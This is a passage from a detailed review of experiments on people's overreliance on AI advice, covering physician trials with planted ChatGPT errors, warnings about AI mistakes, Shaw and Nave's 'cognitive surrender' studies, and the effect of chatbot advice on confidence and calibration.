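|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The scores are averages over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on those three, the unadjusted drop on the other three was twice the average drop, or about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages probably include physicians who never read the faulty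 advice.

Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians safe from wrong advice. It is unknown whether the training helped them at all, because the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), required every participant to complete it first, which left no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. In the cockpit research, students also still made many such errors after Skitka's lesson about them.

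The trial also had no group without AI. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives some idea of how such a group might have scored. Among 58 physicians in Pakistan with similar training, those who could use a language model scored 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

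If the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial would have scored close to 42.6% unaided, even the group with planted errors did much better than it would have alone. Some of the 14 points would then be help the physicians failed to get rather than harm the AI caused. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

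A warning gives people much less knowledge of AI than a course does, and researchers can easily withhold it from a comparison group. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

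In the first experiment, which had 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third neither figure. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, the "80% correct" group 20%, and the third group 29%. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given neither figure, and it appeared in the second half of the AI phase. The two wordings did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence that talking about errors works better than talking about accuracy.

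The second experiment, with 198 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Participants who read it made errors on 17% of the critical samples, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants and included a group that worked without the AI throughout. This time, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on.

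| Errors on the critical samples | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the AI was on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| After it switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The unaided group, a baseline the physicians' trial lacked, got 96% of these samples right, so a lack of domain skill explains almost none of the errors. Dividing the fall in accuracy by that 96%, as before, shows that wrong advice made the warned group miss about 29% of the answers they would have got right, and the unwarned group about 32%. Across the two experiments that used this warning, the pooled error rates were about 24% with it and 32% without it. The warning therefore probably helped modestly, but most of the harm remained.

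Vicente and Matute put more weight on what happened after the AI was switched off. Unwarned participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake significantly more often than the group that had never used it, while the warned group did not differ significantly from that group. The researchers conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either, so the third experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than the second, in which warned participants also made fewer of these mistakes than unwarned ones once they were working alone.

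The participants' estimates suggest why general knowledge helps so little. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with AI said they had noticed it making mistakes. Those who had noticed estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, whether or not the researchers had warned them. In the first experiment, the students with no information gave the most accurate estimate of the three groups but still made the most errors. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and followed it anyway. People who know the error rate still have to look at the sample to find out which recommendations are wrong.

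They could have done so at a glance, so this is a good test of whether people use the skill they have. It is a weaker test of deference when something is at stake, because the patients were imaginary and the online participants received a fixed fee. Individual scores also vary so much around the averages that some participants must have accepted most of the wrong labels while others rejected nearly all of them.

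Warnings were less effective when there was no clearly right answer. Requarth describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. Most of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

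### Warnings about a particular case

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw information that a general warning leaves out: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

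The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the signals added something the training had not. They taught physicians no medicine and little about AI in general, but showed where a second look was worthwhile. If physicians used the signals this way, they must already have been able to correct some of the errors once they looked.

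However, the result could also reflect deference to the traffic light, which was itself automated advice. Physicians may simply have dropped any recommendation it marked as doubtful. To distinguish this from better judgement, researchers would have to introduce deliberate errors into the traffic light too.

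## Reasoning problems with a secretly unreliable chatbot

A physician may accept a faulty diagnosis because the case is too hard to judge alone. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead used trick problems that require no expertise beyond simple arithmetic. They offered people a chatbot they had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and others wrongly.

The problems came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one problem from the original test, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and participants must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the answer that comes to mind is 100 minutes. Anyone who doubts their first answer can check it quickly without looking anything up.

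Many people already know the original problems. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found that over half of 142 online volunteers had seen at least one of them. Shaw and Nave therefore used seven reworded problems. Participants typed in their answers and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It answered other questions normally. The three experiments included 1,372 people in total.

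In Study 1, 359 people worked in a university laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot and 238 with it.

| | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

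### How many errors the chatbot caused

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, partly because its wrong answers were mistakes that people often make unaided. If someone had already settled on 100 minutes and the chatbot gave the same answer, they would count as having followed wrong advice. This probably happened often, since people without the chatbot got 54.2% of the problems wrong. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they used the chatbot, so they could not separate these cases from cases where the chatbot changed someone's mind.

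People also chose when to consult the chatbot. They may have consulted it on the problems they found hardest, or the people who consulted it most may have been worse at such problems. Either way, they would have made many mistakes on those problems without it.

The random assignment allows a correction. Chance decided who had the chatbot and which problems it got wrong, so we can fairly compare accuracy on all the problems with a faulty chatbot, whether or not people consulted it, with accuracy in the group without one. The difference is 45.8 − 31.5, or 14.3 percentage points. People consulted the faulty chatbot on only 52.8% of these problems. If having it available affected accuracy only when they consulted it, the whole fall came from those problems:

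effect per consulted problem = 14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

For every 100 problems on which people consulted the faulty chatbot, it caused about 27 errors. They accepted about 80 of its wrong answers, but would have got roughly 53 of those problems wrong anyway. The published standard errors imply a range of about 18 to 36 errors, which is probably too narrow because the standard errors seem to have been calculated as if each person's answers were independent.

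An effect of 27 points is still large. People rejected the chatbot's wrong answer 20.2% of the time, so they got at most 20.2% of these problems right. Alone, they would have got 27 points more, or at most about 47%. The faulty chatbot therefore reduced their number of right answers by at least 57%.

The calculation assumes that an unopened chatbot has no effect. If its presence distracted people or made them think less carefully, some of the 14.3-point fall came from problems on which nobody consulted it, and 27 is too high; the figure is too low if its presence made them more careful. In the later experiments, people who opened the chatbot once or never were about as accurate as participants working on a problem without it. This is consistent with the assumption, but those people chose to use the chatbot little or not at all and may have differed from the others.

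Requiring everyone to read the advice would have avoided this difficulty. But as Shaw explained to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, showing people a supposed AI answer differs from letting them decide when and how to consult a live chatbot. The optional chatbot makes the experiment more realistic but the follow rate harder to interpret.

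### Intelligence, need for cognition and trust

After working on the problems, participants answered questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table shows the Study 1 results as odds ratios for a person one standard deviation higher on each trait. A ratio of 2 means the odds double, and 0.5 means they halve.

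| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Being right when it was wrong | Accepting its wrong answer after consulting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |

People with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, used the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong. But once people had consulted it, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they accepted its wrong answers. Study 1 also measured the need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People with a higher need for closure did not consult the chatbot more, but they adopted its answers more often after consulting it (odds ratio of 2.11).

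In Study 2, trust again predicted both consulting the chatbot and following its advice. Fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not reliably predict either. Frequent users scored about the same on the 13-item intelligence test (6.12 on average) as people who used the chatbot once or never (6.16).

However, Study 2 does not clearly contradict the intelligence result from Study 1, because its analysis of how often people followed advice pooled right and wrong advice. If intelligent people follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, the two effects can cancel out.

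Shaw and Nave's main paper does not give separate results for these traits in Study 3, but it does give results pooled across all three studies. The odds of a right answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. That ratio was smaller among people with higher fluid intelligence (multiplied by 0.69 per standard deviation) or need for cognition (0.83), and larger among those with more trust in AI (2.81). These estimates imply a ratio of about 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence and 23 for someone one standard deviation below. For trust, the ratios are about 45 and 6.

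So the more intelligent participants depended less on the chatbot's accuracy, but still heavily. We would expect this if skill offers some protection and a tendency to defer remains. However, the ratio combines the benefit of right advice with the harm from wrong advice, so it does not measure overreliance alone.

Another pooled analysis covered only problems on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People with higher intelligence or need for cognition were more likely to reject the wrong answer and find the right one than to accept it. This is weaker evidence of resistance to advice than it seems, because people who are good at such problems make fewer mistakes even without advice. The studies did not test whether more intelligent people gave up a smaller share of their own right answers.

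Trust was the most consistent predictor, but participants rated it after using the chatbot. Some may have trusted it less after catching its mistakes, especially in Study 3, where half the participants learned whether each answer was right. Other research also links favourable views of AI to accepting its advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice.

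Some people may also be easier to persuade in general. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion with how often an adviser changed people's minds. The relationship was positive and similar in size in three experiments, but statistically reliable only in the third and in the pooled data.

### Thirty seconds to answer

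In Study 2, 485 participants could use the chatbot on every problem except one, which they solved alone to provide a baseline. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 228 of them to a limit of 30 seconds per problem. On the baseline problem, accuracy was 32.6% for participants with the time limit and 46.9% for the rest.

The time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more. They opened it on 49.9% of problems with the limit and 53.9% without it. After opening it, they accepted 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. They accepted 67.4% of its right answers with the limit and 80.3% without it, but this drop may partly reflect people running out of time, since the researchers counted a missing answer as an error. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people distinguished right from wrong advice.

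When the chatbot was right, it still helped people under time pressure. Those who used it at least twice got 71.3% of these problems right, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with unlimited time. When the chatbot was wrong, people who used it at least twice were right only 12.1% of the time under time pressure and 20.4% without time pressure.

In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, time pressure increased the odds of accepting the wrong answer, which they call surrender, relative to rejecting it and answering correctly. The odds ratio was 3.19, with a wide 95% interval of 1.03 to 9.88. But the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by only about four percentage points, to 80%. Cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while cases in which they rejected it but still got the problem wrong rose by about 8 points,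 to 13.8%. The time limit therefore seems to have reduced people's ability to find the right answer more than it increased their willingness to accept a wrong one.

### Bonuses combined with feedback

Study 3 tested whether bonuses and feedback would reduce overreliance. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. As before, everyone solved one problem without the chatbot.

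| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers accepted after consulting the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Share of unaided accuracy lost when it was wrong | 28% | 29% |

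The bonus and feedback made people reject wrong advice more than twice as often and accept right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave take this as a sign that people were monitoring the chatbot more carefully.

People may have rejected more wrong answers and agreed with more right ones simply because they could solve more problems themselves, even if they were no more suspicious of the chatbot. Accuracy without the chatbot rose by 21.8 percentage points, almost as much as the rejection rate. The last row, which divides the fall in accuracy by accuracy without the chatbot, shows that people lost almost the same share of their right answers in both groups. By this measure, the bonus and feedback did not reduce overreliance.

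That last comparison is imprecise because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot. The true difference could be ten percentage points or more in either direction. The calculation also includes problems on which a faulty chatbot was available but people did not consult it. Still, the experiment's evidence that people thought harder is much stronger than its evidence that they became better at resisting the chatbot in particular.

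### Effort and ability

Study 3 shows that many people were not using all their ability. The bonus and feedback were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally able at the start. The group that received them solved 64.2% of the unaided problems, while the other group solved 42.4%. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that whether people deliberate is often "not about capacity", because the thinking required is easy. He gives the example of multiplying 1,347 by 12, which someone might do for $100 but not for nothing.

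This fits the cost-benefit account of checking and the maze experiments in which higher bonuses made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. It also resembles an older explanation of why people fail such trick problems without any advice. The "cognitive miserliness" hypothesis is that people who fail are unwilling to spend the time and effort to go beyond their first thought. Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2017) examined this hypothesis using the response times of 391 people.

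Unlike a bonus, feedback can teach people something. Someone who answers "100 minutes" and learns that this is wrong may realise that the problems are designed to mislead, and look for the trick in the next one. They may also learn that the chatbot makes mistakes. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Adding a group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback would have separated their effects.

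Other evidence suggests that financial incentives can reduce reliance on AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people seek and follow AI advice less and answer more accurately. The questions were difficult and the AI's advice on them was wrong, so the result extends beyond problems that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

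Effort cannot fully explain the results of Study 3. Even with the bonus and feedback, people got 35.8% of the unaided problems wrong. Some may have lacked the ability to solve them, and others may not have noticed that their first answer needed checking. The study was also online, and although the researchers told participants not to use outside help, those who could earn money for right answers had more reason to look them up, which might account for part of the improvement.

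Even with a bonus and feedback, people lost 29% of their right answers to wrong advice. This is the strongest evidence for a tendency to defer, because they could have solved these problems alone and had a reason to do so. But it does not prove blind deference, since some may have thought about the problem and found the chatbot's explanation convincing.

### The theory of cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave interpret their results through a "Tri-System Theory" of thinking. It builds on a distinction, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They add AI as System 3, reasoning outside the brain that people can use to support or replace their own thinking.

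Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive offloading" for cases where AI supports a person's own reasoning. A person doing a budget might give the sums to a calculator but still decide what to add and whether the total makes sense. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave describe this as a broader dependence than automation bias, one in which the user stops deliberating and may come to regard the AI's reasoning as their own. They expect it to be more common when people are short of time, know little about the subject, trust AI or want to avoid effort.

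The three studies measure surrender using problems on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across all three, people accepted its answer in 73.2% of these cases, which counts as surrender. In 19.7%, they rejected it and answered correctly, which counts as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still answered incorrectly. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave describes the method as a clear way to measure surrender that researchers can use to test remedies.

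However, the classification records only the final answer, while the definition concerns how a person reached it. If someone works on the widget problem for two minutes, wrongly concludes that the answer is 100 minutes and then finds that the chatbot agrees, they count as having surrendered. Someone who ignores the chatbot's reply and solves the problem alone counts as having offloaded, although they delegated nothing. To identify surrender more reliably, researchers could ask participants for an answer before the chatbot becomes available, record how long they spend on its reply and ask them to explain their answer.

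Shaw and Nave also treat the large gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice as a sign of surrender. But anyone who uses advice, even after considering it carefully, will do better when it is right. Nave acknowledges in the Capitol Forum interview that right advice would improve accuracy whatever people did, and puts more weight on the finding that people did worse with wrong advice than with no chatbot. That finding shows that wrong advice did harm, but it cannot show that people stopped thinking.

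Following the chatbot was a reasonable strategy in Study 1. It was right about half the time, while people working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer could expect to do slightly better than the average person without it. People with the chatbot averaged about 51%. Participants also had no reason to suspect that the researchers had tampered with a familiar product. In Study 3, people with the bonus and feedback could solve 64.2% of the problems alone and averaged 63.3% with the chatbot, so it gave them no overall benefit.

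Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when an AI is reliably better than the user, but they argue that it involves more than saving effort, because people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so feel less need to examine them. They designed Study 3 partly to test this. If people deferred only because they thought the AI was accurate, learning that it made mistakes should have weakened their deference. People who received feedback still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers after consulting the chatbot.

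The test is weak because participants had little time to learn that the chatbot was unreliable. They could use it on only six problems. If they consulted it on about half of them, as participants did in the other studies, they saw about three of its answers, some of them right. They might reasonably have kept trusting a product that had served them well before. The experiments also did not vary how fluent or confident the chatbot sounded, or compare it with a human adviser or a plain answer sheet, so they do not show that people deferred because of the chatbot's manner or because it was an AI.

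Other researchers have used the theory to explain data from outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) blames surrender for a decline in what students retained from mathematics problems, on the grounds that calculators and search engines had not caused a similar decline. But students who let a chatbot do their homework will practise less whether they trust its reasoning or just want to finish sooner, so the loss of learning, even if real, does not show which motive caused it.

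Shaw told Dolan that the experiments cleanly demonstrate surrender on structured problems but don't fully describe how people use AI. The problems had definite right answers, nothing serious depended on them, and each person used the chatbot only briefly. Shaw advises people who want to preserve their own skills to form an answer first and then use AI to challenge it. Ordinary chatbot use would then resemble the judge-advisor design from the measurement debate.

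### Errors on easy tasks

People might become more cautious about a chatbot's other answers after it fails a problem they can solve in a moment, but only if they notice the failure. In Study 1, participants received no feedback, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong chatbot answers increased.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) made the errors obvious in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the use of the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. They got to use it only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, and they paid that price, so it was in their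 interest to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to be more damaging because they would make the tool seem less predictable.

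People learned from the number of failures, but perhaps less than they should have. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would value its use at 45 cents after one failure in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. Over that range, the expected reward fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. The bids were also always below the expected reward, which suggests that people were cautious about the tool from the start. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have bid less to allow for the effort or the chance of writing the instructions badly.

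Easy failures did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than hard failures. Two earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, also found that people judged an AI less accurate after it failed at something easy. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, while those who did so more often showed no such difference. People who follow AI more closely may already expect it to fail at simple tasks.

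Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use a tool, not willingness to accept a particular wrong answer. Their tool also failed predictably, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so participants could learn where it was weak. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, by contrast, gave wrong answers at random, so participants could identify them only by working through the problem.

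## Confidence when the AI is almost always wrong

Shaw and Nave's problems needed only simple arithmetic, so people could in principle work out when the chatbot was wrong. Effort helps less when people must remember a detail, such as the colour of a turtle in a film. They can still avoid being misled by saying "I don't know", but this requires good calibration, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. Some people may lack the skill of judging what they know. Or access to AI may distort most people's confidence, even if they judge their own knowledge well without it.

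### How researchers score calibration

The simplest score is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers. Suppose two people each answer ten questions, get five right and report an average confidence of 80%. Both are overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though one reports 80% every time and the other reports 100% for each right answer and 60% for each wrong one.

The second person's confidence is far more useful, because they could keep the answers they are sure of and take advice on the rest. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the first person, no better than a coin toss, and 1 for the second.

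Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of five answers and gets three right, then is 50% sure of each of five others and gets four right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 70%, so the simple score is zero. But they were 30 points too confident about the first five and 30 points too doubtful about the rest. Researchers can detect this by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, which gives 30 points here.

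### Film questions that mislead a chatbot

In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to Step 3.5 Flash, a language model whose name they never saw.

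In Study 1a, participants with the AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those without it. But the model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers gave anyone who asked for advice one of three answers recorded earlier from the same model. In that study, participants with the AI declined 3% of the questions, and those without it declined 44%.

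The fall in "I don't know" answers does not by itself show overreliance. In these two studies, someone who had no idea what the team wore lost nothing by typing in the chatbot's suggestion. Study 2 is more informative because the researchers also scored the answers and asked its 812 participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. About half of the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they declined to answer.

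| Study 2 | No payment, no AI | No payment, AI | Payment, no AI | Payment, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.6% | 10.0% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Wrong | 55.1% | 88.6% | 45.5% | 80.9% |
| Declined | 17.3% | 1.4% | 21.1% | 1.8% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 2.0 | 65.9 | 4.3 | 56.2 |

Without payment, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by about 34 percentage points. About 18 of those points came from a fall in right answers and 16 from a fall in "I don't know" answers. The lost right answers are the clearer sign of overreliance, because people could have given them without help. People lost 64% of their right answers (the fall in accuracy divided by unaided accuracy, as before).

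Even 64% may be too low. One recorded answer (the turtle was green) matched an answer the researchers accepted, and another (the uniform was white with dark blue trim) partly matched one. Someone who copied every recorded answer would have scored about 6% or 11%, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform answer. Participants with AI scored 10%, so many of their remaining correct answers may have come from the model.

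### How declined answers affect the gap

The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew from 2 points to 66. Both averages include questions that participants declined, which are counted as not correct even though participants rated their confidence on them. How this affects the gap depends on what participants meant by those ratings.

If people without AI rated their confidence at 0 whenever they declined to answer, they were about 36% confident in the answers they gave and got 33% of them right, so the gap was still about 2 points. If they rated it at 100 because they were certain they didn't know, they were about 15% confident in the answers they gave, and underconfident by about 19 points. People with AI declined so rarely that their gap is between 65 and 67 points either way. AI therefore widened the gap by at least 64 points.

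People stopped declining to answer, but this explains only a small part of the 46-point rise in confidence. Even if declined answers had a confidence of 0, replacing them with answers held at the usual unaided confidence would raise confidence by only about 6 points.

The small gap without AI shows that people were not generally overconfident about these films on their own. They may still have misjudged themselves on individual questions, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

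### Payment and unsolicited advice

A right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense to them. But at the rates in the table, they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question. Their main mistake was overconfidence, since it made them willing to answer.

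In Study 2, the researchers explained the payment terms only at the start. In Study 3, with 843 people, they repeated the terms before every question and dropped the confidence ratings, which they thought might have encouraged guessing. In Study 4, with 853 people, they displayed the AI's answer automatically.

| | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI | Share of right answers lost |
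|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no payment | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 62% |
| Study 3, payment | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% | 41% |
| Study 4, no payment | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 73% |
| Study 4, payment | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% | 47% |

In both studies, payment did not meaningfully change accuracy without AI, probably because extra effort rarely helps people recall a detail they never noticed. The improvement among people with AI therefore most likely came from following wrong advice less often. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, a bonus and feedback raised unaided accuracy but left the share of lost right answers almost unchanged. The film questions are therefore better evidence than that experiment that money can reduce overreliance.

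In Study 3, paid participants also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. But payment also helped in Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice, so people must have rejected some suggestions after seeing them. Still, paid participants lost between 41% and 48% of their right answers across Studies 2 to 4.

Without payment, people did slightly worse when the advice appeared automatically than when they had to ask for it, though this compares separate groups of participants. Those who had a choice asked for advice on most questions, so showing it automatically changed little.

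### What participants could have known

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. The design does ensure that always deferring would not have helped participants. But whether deferring was sensible depends on what they had reason to expect, and they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong.

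Their experience with better chatbots may have suggested the opposite. In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They reported that all three failed on the hardest question, about a car in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. Each correctly described one character's braided hairstyle, another's pet cat and the football uniform. The experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but a stronger model would have given participants fewer wrong answers.

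Someone who believes that chatbots get three quarters of film questions right has good reason to be about 75% confident in a chatbot's answer. They are misjudging the AI, not their own memory. They may not know that language models are less reliable on details that few people have written about. The researchers did not measure this kind of knowledge. They also gave participants suggestions only from the AI, so a stranger's suggestions might also have led participants to stop saying "I don't know".

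### AI literacy and law-school problems

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reported the finding, mentioned earlier, that people with more AI literacy judge their own performance less accurately. In its first study, 246 people answered 20 LSAT problems and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

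People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21, and 0.20 in a second study), but this explains only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, so people who overrate themselves in general would tend to report both high literacy and high scores. The result is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident. But it gives no sign that learning about AI helps, and in the second study, people with more technical understanding were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

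The second study had 452 participants and included a group without AI. The researchers promised everyone extra pay for an accurate estimate of their own score.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| AUC of confidence ratings | 0.62 | 0.61 |

These figures contradict the headline of Aalto University's statement about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People overestimated themselves almost as much without AI, and were about as poor at telling which of their answers were right. With ChatGPT, their average confidence was 86 in right answers and 83 in wrong ones.

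Most users asked ChatGPT at most one question per problem, according to Aalto University. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in problems and accepting the answers. This was a reasonable strategy, because ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, well above the unaided score.

Much of the participants' overconfidence may have been overconfidence in ChatGPT. After the first study, they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, about 4 too many. They overestimated their own scores with its help by a similar amount, 3.5 problems.

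### Does AI remove differences between skilled and unskilled people?

Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that using AI eliminated the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves most. Their model relates a person's estimated score to their actual one:

actual share right = Φ(θ)

estimated share right = Φ((θ + *b*) ÷ σ)

θ is the person's performance on an unbounded scale, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it to a share between 0 and 1. A positive bias *b* raises everyone's estimate. The noise σ reflects how little people know about their own performance. When σ is above 1, it pulls estimates towards 50%. This lowers strong performers' estimates the most, widening the difference between how much weak and strong performers overestimate themselves.

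In the second study, the central estimates were *b* = 0.75 and σ = 1.53 without AI, and *b* = 0.63 and σ = 1.13 with it. Under the model, someone who got 30% right without AI would estimate 56%, and someone who got 80% right would estimate 85%. With AI, the same two scores would produce estimates of 54% and 90%. The weaker performer would overestimate by about 21 percentage points more than the stronger one without AI, and by about 13 points more with it, so AI appears to have narrowed the difference but not removed it.

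A person's score with AI is also a poor measure of their own skill. Scores with ChatGPT clustered around the score ChatGPT could achieve alone, and the people who used it never took the test without it. The study therefore cannot show whether people with weak reasoning skills misjudge themselves more when they use AI.

### Confidence in the AI's answers

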